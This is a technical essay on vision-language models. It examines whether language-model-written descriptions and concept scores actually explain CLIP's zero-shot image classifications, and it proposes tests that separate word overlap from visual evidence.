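In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a hen scores 0.281 for "cock" and 0.280 for "hen", so the name alone gives the wrong answer. The descriptors for "hen" average 0.22 and those for "cock" 0.21. Averaging name and descriptors equally gives 0.250 for "hen" and 0.2455 for "cock", which corrects the answer. Without the names, the hen descriptors might lose to those for a sparrow or grouse that score 0.23. Descriptors can therefore help when added to the class name even if accuracy collapses without it, and only a comparison that keeps the name can show whether they do.

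Removing the name can also change what a descriptor means, which is why Menon and Vondrick kept it. Some of the lost accuracy may come from descriptors that no longer make sense without it.

The 15.5% could also overstate what the descriptions can do, because deleting the class name from the front of the prompt does not remove it from any released descriptor that contains it. In the supplement to their paper, Gare and colleagues report removing strings with explicit class names from the pool they used for their own method. But they label the descriptors behind the 15.5% "as released", which suggests that they scored those without the same cleaning. Leaked names are unlikely to explain the whole figure, because they reached 19.4% with descriptors chosen from the cleaned pool with the help of images. Searching the released file for class names and rerunning the test without them would show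 how much of the 15.5% comes from leaked names.

### Choosing the descriptions with images

Gare and colleagues think the trouble is that GPT-3 wrote about the class name without seeing the images. Their alternative keeps the phrases and changes how each class gets its own:

1. Collect a large pool of attribute phrases and compute CLIP's similarity between every phrase and every training image.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labelled classes from these similarities.
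3. For each class, keep the five phrases with the largest weights.
4. Assign a new image to the class whose five phrases have the highest average similarity to it, with no class name in any prompt.

This raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4% with GPT-3's descriptors as the pool, and to 23.8% with a larger pool from two attribute datasets, VAW and LSA. Accuracy reached 45.5% without the limit of five phrases and with 16 training images per class.

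Because the pool was nearly the same, the rise from 15.5% to 19.4% shows that GPT-3 had produced better phrases for many classes than the ones on those classes' own lists. The results of Gare and colleagues don't support their further claim that the selection, rather than the vocabulary, makes attributes informative. Without the limit of five, the same selection reached 45.5% with the larger pool but only 18.1% with GPT-3's, so the vocabulary accounts for 27 points. The selection also learned from labelled images, which GPT-3 did not have, and the comparison changed the number of phrases per class as well as the choice of phrases.

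A large pool of phrases can also score highly for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In another experiment, Gare and colleagues described each image by its similarity to 1,024 texts and trained a linear classifier on the result. Attribute phrases gave 71.1%, but random strings gave 65.4%. Similarities to enough arbitrary texts preserve most of the information in CLIP's image embedding, so a classifier trained on labelled examples can recover the class from them. The 5.7-point difference is a better estimate of what meaning contributes in this experiment than the 71.1%. The 45.5% result has no random-string control. The same caution applies to concept bottleneck models, many of which also learn weights for a long list of phrases.

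GPT-3 describes a strawberry as a small red fruit with green leaves, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless drawing. When Gare and colleagues selected phrases using the sketches, they got "heart-shaped" and "dotted". They say that "red" and "ripe" count against every strawberry in that dataset.

This shows how a description can be true of a class and false of every image in the test set. It is less clear whether such descriptions lower accuracy. With the class name present, GPT-3's descriptors raised accuracy on the sketches from 31.6% to 33.8%, though the baseline was again the bare name. Gare and colleagues report accuracy on sketches for their own class attributes, but they selected those phrases on ordinary photographs, so the figures do not measure the benefit of "heart-shaped" and "dotted". Roth and colleagues offer better evidence that real descriptions work less well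 when the type of image changes. Random text beat GPT-3's descriptors by 0.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch and by more than 2 points on two other unusual test sets, one of artistic renditions and one of photographs chosen to be difficult.

Words about the style of the pictures may be more useful. Gare and colleagues compared unlabelled sketches with ordinary ImageNet photographs to find which attributes were more common in the sketches, and put the top five into the template "A {attribute} photo of a {class}". Accuracy on the sketches was 35.3%, against 33.3% for "A photo of a {class}". They averaged five templates with the attributes but used only one without them, so part of the 2-point gain may again come from averaging. Random adjectives would have been a useful control.

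With the class name back in the prompts, the selected attributes made little difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 59.5% with five attributes per class and 60.8% with a hundred, compared with 59.5% for GPT-3's descriptors. Gare and colleagues attribute much of this kind of gain to averaging. They put more weight on the result with very few labelled images, where their method reached 60.1% with one image per class, compared with 57.2% for CoOp, an established method for tuning prompts. But Roth and colleagues had reached 60.1% on the same version of CLIP with random words, such as "foot loud", and no labelled images. Their template was different, so the match isn't exact, but it is hard to credit the attributes with the 60.1% when random words did as well.

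Descriptions help more when CLIP cannot interpret the class name. On iNaturalist, whose classes have scientific names, CLIP scored 3% with the names and 7.25% with attributes that Gare and colleagues selected from a few images per class. Menon and Vondrick added five pictures each of the ship Ever Given and the online game Wordle to ImageNet's test images. Searches by name found one picture of the ship and none of Wordle, while searches with GPT-3's descriptors found all ten. Ten pictures is a small sample, but random words could hardly have found them all.

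### Using the class name only once

Ma and colleagues designed a test that keeps the name and prevents repeated copies of it from improving the average. One prompt contains the class name, and all the others are bare descriptions. For an image embedding $v$, a name prompt $t_k$ and $m$ description embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_m$, the score is

$$\text{score}(k) = w \, (v \cdot t_k) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v \cdot u_j ,$$

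up to a constant factor, where $w$ sets how much the name counts. This comes closer than any of the previous comparisons to asking what the descriptions add beside the name. The results below are for ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Name alone | Own list | Random list | Selected with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 62.0% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 51.7% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.9% | 43.3% | 41.5% | 49.9% |
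| DTD (textures) | 43.1% | 43.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Flowers102 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 66.4% |

"Own list" means the descriptors that GPT-3 wrote for the class, and "random list" means descriptors drawn from the lists of all classes. Except on the satellite images, the two differ by at most 0.2 points in this table. Ma and colleagues report the best accuracy over all values of $w$, and a very large $w$ reproduces the result for the name alone. A useless list will therefore score about the same as the name alone, or slightly higher by chance, so a gain of 0.1 points is weak evidence that the descriptors help.

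The last column shows Ma and colleagues' reply to the sceptics, a method that selects descriptions for each image. CLIP first uses the class names to pick the three most likely classes. The method then looks up how similar each description is, on average, to labelled images of those classes, and gives each class the five descriptions that best separate it from the other two. This produced gains of 2 to 9 points on the specialised datasets and 0.7 on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues conclude that the meaning of descriptions does help classification, provided the right descriptions are selected.

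The gains on birds, textures and flowers are too large to dismiss as averaging. The satellite result is less certain, because EuroSAT has no separate training images and Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether the 1,000 images per class they used for selection overlapped with the test images. It is harder to tell whether the gains come from the descriptions' meaning. The examples they print of selected descriptions include "stretchy and flexible" for the texture "stained" and "often surrounded by loose debris" for "crosshatched", and neither phrase fits its texture. These phrases presumably separate the classes in CLIP's embedding space for some other reason, much as random strings can, and an explanation that included them would be wrong even if the prediction were right.

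Some of the other examples contain part of the class name, although the method is supposed to exclude it. The class "highway or road" gets "road markings" and "surrounded by parking lots or roads", and the texture "meshed" gets "fine mesh-like structure". Road markings are a visible feature, so the phrase may be a useful description, but it could also score well just because it contains "road". A search for complete class names will miss such cases, so the search should cover each word of the name, other forms of the word and common synonyms. The test should then be run with and without the matching phrases.

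Ma and colleagues also set $w$ to zero, which removes the name from the final score. Descriptions from a newer language model, Llama 3, then reached 11.7% on ImageNet, roughly in line with the 15.5% that Gare and colleagues found. The selected descriptions reached 50.1%, but this is not comparable with the figures from prompts that never use a name, because CLIP had already used the class names to narrow the choice to three. Picking one of the three at random would be right up to a third of the time.

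### Descriptions that score well and describe nothing

One can also search for the descriptions that bring a class's text closest to its images and then read them. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) did this by training a language model, Mistral-7B, with a reward for descriptions that were similar to photographs of their class. A penalty kept the text from drifting too far from ordinary language. Across seven vision-language models and six datasets, the resulting descriptions classified images better than 80 standard templates in 33 of the 42 combinations.

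Many of these descriptions were just "Click to enlarge photo of" or a similar phrase, followed by the class name. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the descriptions by whether they gave any information about the class, and its answers matched theirs on 86.3% of a sample. In 10 of the 33 successful combinations, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. They tested the two kinds separately in the other 23. Informative descriptions alone beat the templates in 19 of these, and uninformative ones gave a considerable gain in 16.

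How much the facts in a description help depends on the dataset. For CLIP on flowers, the templates scored 63.3%, the uninformative descriptions 72.2% and the informative ones 73.8%, so most of the 10.5-point gain came without any facts about flowers. On birds, the templates scored 51.5%, the uninformative descriptions 46.5% and the informative ones 52.9%, so descriptions improved on the templates only when they were informative.

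Some informative descriptions, such as "The bobolink is a North American bird," include nothing about appearance. On flowers, CLIP scored 73.5% with non-visual descriptions of this kind and 66.9% with visual ones. One possible reason is that words such as "perennial plant" help the text encoder interpret names like "balloon flower" or "desert-rose" by indicating what kind of thing they refer to. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the gain comes from clearer wording rather than visual information.

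The reward is limited because it measures how well a description fits images of its own class without accounting for other classes it also fits, and the descriptions normally include the class name. High-scoring text may therefore resemble the captions that usually accompany such pictures. For SigLIP, a more recent model than CLIP, training turned the descriptions of a Chihuahua into stories about someone's pet that had died. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues then added "Click to enlarge." to the standard template on a dataset of dog breeds. SigLIP's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.2%, and CLIP's fell from 58.5% to 58.3%.

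Descriptions also transfer imperfectly between models. CLIP classified flowers with 73.7% accuracy using descriptions that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues had tuned for it, but with 69.8% using those tuned for ALIGN, a similar model from Google. A descriptor list that helps one model may need retesting before use with another.

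## Reading concept scores without mistaking word overlap for evidence

A concept-based classifier explains a prediction with a list of phrases, each with a number. For a photograph of a tiger shark, EZPC's list begins with "a shark cage" at 0.028. That number is the product of two scores, and only one of them depends on the photograph, so it doesn't measure how clearly the photograph shows a cage. The other score measures how much the concept counts for the class, and its meaning depends on where the model got it.

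### Weights learned from labelled images

In most concept bottleneck models, the weights come from labelled images. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, describe a typical version. They compute CLIP's similarity between each image and each phrase, train a linear classifier on those similarities, and define the importance of concept $j$ for class $k$ as

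$$\text{importance}_j(x,k) = w_{kj} \times a_j(x) ,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the image-side score and $w_{kj}$ is the weight that the classifier learned. The class name is not in the formula, so a shared word can act only on the image side. A large weight for "a shark cage" would mean that training images with this label tended to score high on the phrase, either because they show cages or because the phrase contains "shark".

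Yan and colleagues also found early evidence that the phrases in such a model need not mean anything. On the 200 bird species of CUB, they compared GPT-3's attributes with strings of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the attributes. They lost little accuracy with 256 phrases, but much more with 64. Gare and colleagues' random-string experiment gave a similar result on ImageNet three years later.

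Some linear algebra explains why. The image embedding in this version of CLIP has 512 numbers. Put 512 phrase embeddings into the rows of a matrix $P$, so that the list of image-side scores is $s = Pv$. If $P$ has an inverse, then any linear classifier with weights $u$ on the embedding can be rewritten as one on the scores:

$$u \cdot v = (u P^{-1}) \cdot s .$$

The classifier can therefore recover the original embedding from the concept scores and work with that. This is possible as long as no phrase embedding is a weighted sum of the others. Yan and colleagues conjecture that it works because the embeddings of random texts are nearly at right angles to one another, but that condition is stronger than necessary and hard to reconcile with the average similarity of 0.69 between concept phrases in another CLIP model.

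The scores lose information when there are far fewer phrases than numbers in the embedding, and the choice of phrases then begins to matter. In the same experiment, phrases that paired a colour with "wings", such as "red wings", did worse than random words in long lists but better in short ones.

A short list of attributes is therefore safer to read than a long one, though it still needs care. Yan and colleagues used labelled images to choose 32 attributes and reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 40.6% for 32 attributes sampled evenly from the same pool. But they reached 60.4% when the pool held attributes that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes instead of CUB's 200 bird species. ImageNet also includes birds, so some of those attributes will fit, but an attribute can evidently help separate species even if it wasn't written to describe them.

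### How EZPC takes its weights from names

Ozdemir and colleagues wanted explanations for classes without labelled images too, so EZPC takes the weights from the class names. It starts from a list of concept phrases, 4,751 of them for ImageNet, which GPT-3 had written for an earlier concept bottleneck model. CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and these embeddings form the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. EZPC then trains a projection matrix $A$ of the same shape, which starts out equal to $\Phi$. Column $A_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and EZPC uses it to measure both the image embedding $v$ and the class-name embedding $t_k$:

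$$a_j(x) = v \cdot A_j , \qquad b_j(k) = t_k \cdot A_j , \qquad \text{contribution}_j(x,k) = a_j(x) \times b_j(k) .$$

The class's score is the sum of the contributions, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training changes only $A$ and leaves CLIP fixed.

Training minimises a sum of two losses. The matching loss is the mean squared difference between $A$ and $\Phi$, over all $d \times m$ entries of the matrix:

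$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{dm} \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - \Phi_{ij})^2 .$$

It keeps each direction close to the phrase it started from. The reconstruction loss makes EZPC copy CLIP. For each training image, a softmax turns EZPC's class scores into probabilities $p_k$ and CLIP's own scores into probabilities $q_k$, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} ,$$

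averaged over the batch. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The total is $L_{\text{match}} + \lambda L_{\text{recon}}$, where the number $\lambda$ sets how much copying CLIP counts. Neither loss uses the correct labels of the images.

The training is essential. Ozdemir and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using 80 for training and holding back 20. With $A = \Phi$, which multiplies CLIP's image–phrase similarity by its name–phrase similarity, accuracy was 1.3% on the 80 training classes and zero on the other 20. They explain that the raw phrase embeddings cannot reproduce CLIP's similarities.

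These figures are almost exactly what a model would get by giving every photograph the same label. If that label is one of the 80 classes, it is right for 1.25% of the images from those classes and for none of the other images. This could easily happen because the phrase embeddings are all fairly similar. A class name close to what they have in common gets a large class-side score on nearly every concept, so it is chosen whatever the picture shows. A quick concept explanation built by multiplying raw CLIP similarities is likely to have this problem.

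After training, EZPC is nearly as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet-100, scoring 68.2% to CLIP's 69.3%. Each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the 80 and the 20 classes, which is low if either accuracy is low.

But an accurate copy doesn't guarantee that the printed phrases are right, because the totals leave the individual contributions open. With $v$ and $t_k$ written as rows, the score of a class is $v A A^\top t_k^\top$. For any square matrix $R$ with $R R^\top = I$, which rotates or shuffles the columns of $A$,

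$$v (AR)(AR)^\top t_k^\top = v A R R^\top A^\top t_k^\top = v A A^\top t_k^\top .$$

Assigning the 4,751 directions to the phrases at random would not change any class score or the reconstruction loss. Only the matching loss ties a number to a phrase.

Ozdemir and colleagues show what happens when that tie is weak. At $\lambda = 1$, their list for an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, begins with "a vibrant blue color" and "a blue body". At $\lambda = 100$, it begins with "a whiptail lizard" and includes "a radiator cap" and "a corset", while accuracy rises from 68.2% to 69.2%. They chose $\lambda = 1$ for most datasets, accepting slightly lower accuracy to get more sensible lists. The choice is reasonable, but it means the lists looked sensible partly because the researchers chose $\lambda$ to make them so.

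A list from EZPC also explains EZPC's prediction, which can differ from CLIP's. The two models predict the same class for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100 but only 72.4% on the full ImageNet.

### Weak visual evidence at the top of the list

Ranking concepts by their products can put the one with less support from the picture first. In an example with invented numbers, concept A has an image-side score of 0.10 and a class-side score of 0.30, and concept B has 0.14 and 0.15. The products are 0.030 and 0.021, so A leads the list although B matches the image better. (This assumes that both phrases have similar scores on an average photograph. If B scores 0.14 on everything, its match means little.)

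The product also leaves out the other classes. A classifier chooses the highest score, so what matters is how far a concept raises one class above its rival. For the predicted class $k$ and a rival $r$,

$$\text{score}(x,k) - \text{score}(x,r) = \sum_j a_j(x) \, \big( b_j(k) - b_j(r) \big) .$$

To continue the invented example, let A be "a shark cage", B "dark stripes", the predicted class "tiger shark" and the rival "hammerhead":

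| Concept | Image-side | Class-side, tiger shark | Class-side, hammerhead | Product, tiger shark | Product, hammerhead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "a shark cage" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| B: "dark stripes" | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Total | | | | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.015 |

The tiger shark scores 0.015 higher than the other shark, and the stripes account for 0.014 of that difference. The cage is first in the printed list but hardly affects the choice, because it raises both sharks' scores by about the same amount.

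A shared word affects the choice when it raises the class-side score for only one of the two names. If the cage scored 0.20 instead of 0.29 for "hammerhead", because that name doesn't contain "shark", it would favour the tiger shark by 0.010. A reader can see this from both factors for the predicted class and the runner-up, but not from the ten largest products alone.

Comparing a class with a rival doesn't test whether the image-side scores are right. If the photograph scores 0.14 for "dark stripes" because of ripples on the water, stripes will still appear to decide the classification.

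### Sharks, a seascape and a red bird

EZPC's published lists give the products for single images but only the ranking for whole classes, so they leave most of these questions open. A reader can still rule out some explanations.

The tiger shark's list continues with "a shark" (0.025), "other sharks" (0.021) and "a shark fin" (0.016). A photograph of a shark should score high on "a shark", and a fin is probably visible. A reader would have to look at the picture to check "other sharks" and "a shark cage". The four leading phrases all contain a word from the class name, as expected if shared words were raising the scores, but a list of real shark features would contain that word too. None of the ten phrases mentions a tiger, so the list shows no sign that the word "tiger" in the class name has distorted the scores.

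"A shark cage" also leads the list for the hammerhead, whose displayed name doesn't contain "shark". This is some evidence against the simplest lexical explanation, that the phrase scores high because it repeats a word from the class name. CLIP presumably places "hammerhead" near sharks even without the shared word. Similarly, half of the top ten concepts for one "drake" image mention a duck, including "a duck call", which is a whistle for hunters, and "a person feeding the duck". A search for words shared by class name and concept would not flag either list.

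The hammerhead list may not involve the class name. Ozdemir and colleagues describe it as an average of "concept activations" over nine images, but they use that term for the image-side scores in one place and for the products in another. If they averaged the image-side scores, the cage's top rank comes entirely from the photographs and the concept direction.

For an image of the sea, the leading concepts are "a beach" (0.037), "reefs" (0.033) and "a hammock" (0.031). There is no hammock in the picture, and "a hammock" shares no word with the class name. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute its score to an association with the class. That is plausible, since hammocks and the sea appear together in many holiday pictures, but it doesn't settle which factor is responsible. The photograph may resemble pictures with captions about hammocks, the word "sea" may be close to "a hammock" in the text encoder,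 or both. Reporting the two factors separately would settle this without a new experiment.

The cardinal, a red songbird, has the strangest list. For one image, the top concept is "a red crest on the head" (0.020), which is correct, but the top ten also include "a checkered or solid red sauce" (0.009), "chili peppers" (0.007) and "a pack of dholes" (0.007). Dholes are reddish wild dogs from Asia. They can appear in a bird's list because Ozdemir and colleagues considered CUB's own 370 concepts too few and added ImageNet's, and ImageNet has a class for dholes.

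It is tempting to explain each of these. Peppers, red sauce and dholes are all more or less red, so the model may be responding to the bird's colour. "Cardinal" is also a title in the Catholic Church and the name of a shade of red, so the class name could be responsible as well. (None of the ten concepts has anything to do with a church.) But the lists for other birds in CUB make these stories less convincing. The supplement to the paper prints the ten leading concepts for six other species:

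| Concept on the cardinal's list | Other species with the same concept in their top ten |
|---|---|
| a red crest on the head | American goldfinch, crested auklet, green violetear, red-faced cormorant |
| a checkered or solid red sauce | American goldfinch, green violetear, hooded merganser |
| chili peppers | American goldfinch, green violetear |

The names "goldfinch" and "violetear" have no link to peppers or sauce, so an odd concept does not prove a lexical cause. Certain phrases may score fairly high for many birds, whatever the birds are called. This seems more likely than the pepper direction responding to any bright colour. Peppers do come in yellow, like the goldfinch, and green, like the violetear hummingbird, but colour would not explain the red sauce for the merganser.

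The table also weakens the case for the concept that looked right. "A red crest on the head" ranks third on the American goldfinch's list, though the goldfinch has no red crest. The phrase appears on the lists of four of the six species other than the cardinal, so its place at the top of the cardinal's list is weaker evidence than it seemed. One can correct for this by subtracting the concept's average score over all the birds and checking whether the cardinal still stands out. The crest scored 0.020, against 0.007 for the peppers, so it might well survive the correction, but the class-level lists don't include the scores needed to check.

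"A large crane on deck", which appears for the indigo bunting at $\lambda = 100$, is another case where an easy explanation is poorly supported. A crane is also a bird, but the radiator cap and the corset are on the same list and have no second meaning that links them to birds. The crane also ranks sixth for the tiger shark, where a link to boats is a better explanation than a link to birds.

Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant concepts for the cardinal may come from noise in CLIP's embedding space or from limits of the concept vocabulary, and in a shorter workshop version they call this likely. They do not mention shared words as a possible cause. The dholes support the vocabulary explanation, since nobody writing a list of concepts for birds would have included them. "Noise" is harder to assess because it could cover phrases that score high for everything, unintended meanings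 of words, and the effects of training on the directions, and each would need a different fix.

### Which text stood for the class

Judging word overlap requires the exact text that the encoder received, which is only partly clear for EZPC. The supplement gives each concept as "a photo of" followed by the phrase. For the classes, Ozdemir and colleagues write there that they computed "text embeddings for all dataset class names", and their formula has no template. But the paper's overview diagram shows the text encoder receiving "a photo of a blue jay".

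The code would settle this, but a copy made on 31 March 2026 of the code page for *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts (EZPC)* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) has only the notice "Code coming soon".

The template probably matters little for the rankings, since it would be the same for every class, but the class name matters more. ImageNet's full entry for the hammerhead is "hammerhead, hammerhead shark", which contains the word "shark". The hammerhead is therefore evidence against a shared word only if the encoder received "hammerhead" alone. Anyone who publishes concept lists could remove this doubt by printing the encoded text next to each class.

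### What happens when the top concepts are removed

Ozdemir and colleagues tested their explanations by removing concepts from the sum. For each of 5,000 images from ImageNet-100, they subtracted the largest contributions from the class score and counted how often the prediction changed:

| Concepts removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| The top one | 5.9% |
| The top three | 9.9% |
| The top five | 13.2% |
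| The top ten | 16.9% |
| Ten at random | 1.4% |

They conclude from the difference between 16.9% and 1.4% that the concepts are "causally used by CLIP for decision making" and do not reflect spurious correlations.

The result shows that EZPC uses the concepts at the top of its lists, but this outcome was nearly guaranteed. The model adds up the concepts' contributions, and the top ten are by definition the largest, so removing them will nearly always change the sum more than removing ten typical ones.

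The removal test doesn't show that the concepts are visible. Removing "a hammock" from the score for "sea" lowers it by 0.031, although the picture contains no hammock. The test also doesn't depend on the phrases. If they were shuffled among the directions, so that the leading concept for a shark read "a padded armrest", the figures in the table would stay the same. A spurious correlation that the model relies on would also pass, since removing it would change predictions too. Finding out whether a concept is visible requires looking at the image, or covering the object and checking whether the image-side score falls.

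The claim about CLIP also needs some caution, because the experiment changes only EZPC's sum. On ImageNet-100 the two models agree on most images, so EZPC predicts CLIP's choice of class fairly well. But the same totals can be divided among the phrases in many ways, so this agreement isn't evidence that CLIP divides them as EZPC does.

The meaning of a changed prediction also depends on whether Ozdemir and colleagues removed concepts from the rival classes too, which they leave unclear. Suppose "a shark" adds 0.025 to the scores of both the tiger shark and the hammerhead. Removing it from both would leave their order unchanged, but removing it from the tiger shark alone could change the prediction to hammerhead, even though the concept favoured neither class.

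The figures are more useful for judging how much the list leaves out. When the ten leading concepts were removed, 83.1% of the predictions were unchanged. Ozdemir and colleagues also report that the median image has 190 concepts with a contribution above 0.01, which together must add more than 1.9 to the score. The top ten account for about 0.23 on average. Much of the remainder probably supports several classes equally and so does not affect which class is chosen, but the ten printed phrases are still a small sample of what goes into the score. Ozdemir and colleagues argue that a ranking is enough to explain a prediction without limiting the number of active concepts, but their own figures make this doubtful for a list of ten.

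### Keeping the class name out of the list

Some methods choose the concepts for an image before any class name comes in. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild the image embedding as a sum of a few phrase embeddings $c_j$,

$$v \approx \sum_j w_j c_j , \qquad w_j \geq 0 ,$$

and look for the solution with the fewest non-zero weights that is still close enough to $v$. They recommend about 10 to 30 concepts per image. The printed number is $w_j$, which depends on the image and on the other phrases but not on the predicted class. (CLIP's images and texts lie in separate regions of the embedding space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image from the images and the average phrase from the phrases.)

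The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of web captions. Bhalla and colleagues drop a two-word phrase if its embedding has a similarity above 0.9 to the average of its two words' embeddings. This could help with cases like the shark cage. If CLIP's embedding of "shark cage" is that close to the average, SpLiCE would drop the phrase and describe a caged shark with the two separate words. In a photograph of a shark without a cage, the image's match with "shark" would then no longer help "cage" get a weight.

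Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a similar sum in their method, Z-CBM, with a vocabulary of about five million phrases from image captions. For each image, it works in three steps:

1. Retrieve the 2,048 phrases whose embeddings are most similar to the image.
2. Rebuild the image embedding from those phrases with as few of them as possible, which removes most near-duplicates.
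3. Compare the rebuilt embedding with the name of each class and choose the closest.

The class name plays no part until the last step. But that step brings back the product of two scores, because, leaving aside a rescaling that is the same for every class,

$$\Big( \sum_j w_j c_j \Big) \cdot t_k = \sum_j w_j \, ( c_j \cdot t_k ) ,$$

and $c_j \cdot t_k$ is the similarity between a concept phrase and a class name. A shared word can still raise the score of a class there. It just doesn't show in the list, which gives only the weights $w_j$. The same holds for SpLiCE when people use its rebuilt embeddings to classify images, although *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as mainly a method of interpretation. So the lists from these methods are better than EZPC's as descriptions of the image and less complete as explanations of the label.

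Retrieved phrases can also be wrong about the image. A photograph of a shark may retrieve "a shark cage" because of the word "shark", and if that phrase fits the embedding slightly better than "a shark" does, the second step may keep "a shark cage" and discard "a shark". Filtering the vocabulary in advance can remove some of these phrases, but not all.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their concepts with human judgements. On CUB, where people labelled 312 bird attributes, Z-CBM's concept accuracy was 60.5%. A concept bottleneck model trained on those labels reached 71.6%, and CDM, which gets its concepts from CLIP and needs training on the dataset, reached 45.6%. This comparison comes closer to testing whether concepts are visible in the image than removing terms from a sum does. However, Z-CBM chose from only those 312 attributes, so its accuracy may be lower with a vocabulary of five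 million.

Ozdemir and colleagues compared all three methods on the same version of CLIP. The accuracies are again harmonic means over the classes used to train EZPC and the held-out classes, and the times are per image on ImageNet-100.

| Method | ImageNet-100 | CUB | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.3% | 47.4% | 5.8 ms |
| EZPC | 68.2% | 46.5% | 5.9 ms |
| Z-CBM | 58.5% | 18.9% | 542 ms |
| SpLiCE | 38.9% | 7.0% | 339 ms |

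EZPC is far ahead in both accuracy and speed. Its lead in accuracy is unsurprising because it was the only one of the three methods trained on these datasets, and it was trained to copy CLIP. The low figures for SpLiCE also conflict with the original paper, in which Bhalla and colleagues found that its zero-shot accuracy was close to CLIP's. Ozdemir and colleagues ran SpLiCE with default settings, and a different limit on the number of concepts might explain part of the gap. Accuracy is a poor reason to trust one method's concept list over another's. EZPC was slightly more accurate at the setting that put a whiptail lizard at the top of a songbird's list than at the setting that put a blue colour there.

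## Testing one suspected word with changed text and changed images

A photograph of a shark may score high on "a shark cage" because of the cage, the shark or both, and a list of concept scores does not show which. An experiment can separate these causes by changing the phrase and the photograph, both of which are easy to change. Removing the class name from every prompt is a less precise test because it can show that a model relies on the name, but not which phrase causes the problem.

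### Four scores for one phrase

The test takes one concept at a time:

1. Write a second phrase that means nearly the same without the suspected word. For "a shark cage", "an underwater cage" will do.
2. Find or make two photographs that differ only in the named feature, here a shark with no cage and the same shark with one.
3. Compute the image-side score of each phrase on each photograph.
4. Compare how much the feature adds to each phrase's score.

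The numbers in this example are invented:

| Phrase | Shark, no cage | Shark with a cage | Added by the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a shark cage" | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| "an underwater cage" | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Added by the wording with "shark" | 0.09 | 0.02 | |

The cage raises the score for "an underwater cage" by 0.10, so the image encoder evidently responds to cages. The score for "a shark cage" was already 0.26 without a cage and rises by only 0.03 with one, so it mostly reflects the shark.

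The four scores show only that the cage has little effect on the score for "a shark cage". Testing a picture of empty sea would show what does affect it. If the empty sea scored 0.15 for that phrase, the shark would add 0.11 and the cage 0.03.

The difference between the two effects of the cage is

$$(0.29 - 0.26) - (0.27 - 0.17) = -0.07 .$$

If the word "shark" only added 0.09 to the score of every shark picture, this difference would be zero. "A shark cage" would rank too high in the concept list for every shark, but its score would still rise by 0.10 when a cage appeared, and subtracting its average score over shark photographs would correct the list. A difference of −0.07 means that the phrase's score has also lost most of its response to the cage, and subtracting an average can't restore that response.

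If adding the cage barely raises the score of either phrase, the test provides no evidence about shared words. CLIP may be unable to detect thin bars under water, or both phrases may describe the cage poorly.

If a model takes its weights from text, the same replacement also tests the class side, without any image. Suppose "a shark cage" has a similarity of 0.80 to "tiger shark" and 0.70 to "hammerhead", while "an underwater cage" has 0.61 and 0.60. Replacing "shark" with "underwater" removes nearly all of the preference for "tiger shark", which falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

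### Choosing the replacement

Every replacement changes more than the shared word. Replacing "a shark cage" with "an underwater cage" removes "shark" but also adds "underwater", which fits any photograph taken in the sea and may account for some of the new phrase's 0.17. Using several replacements, such as "a diver's cage" and "a steel cage in the sea", is therefore better. If the cage adds much more to the scores of all the replacements than to the score of "a shark cage", the word "shark" is the most likely reason.

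Researchers have measured how much harmless rewording changes the scores of several models. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, kept 40,000 photographs fixed and changed their captions. Some changes preserved the meaning, often only adding an opening such as "In this image". Others replaced one object, colour or number with a wrong one.

| Model | Average shift, same meaning | Average drop, wrong meaning | Original beats wrong caption |
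|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

Harmless rewording changes the score by about 0.01 or less for the three CLIP-type models. The invented effects of 0.09 and 0.10 would therefore clearly be too large for such rewording to explain, and the 0.03 effect probably would be as well.

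The size of the effect depends on the feature, though. For CLIP ViT-B/16, a wrong object lowered the score by 0.037, a wrong colour by 0.015 and a wrong number by only 0.004. The test should therefore work for a cage and be harder for "a grey fin". It will probably fail for "five gill slits", because a wrong number changes this model's score less than a harmless rewording does.

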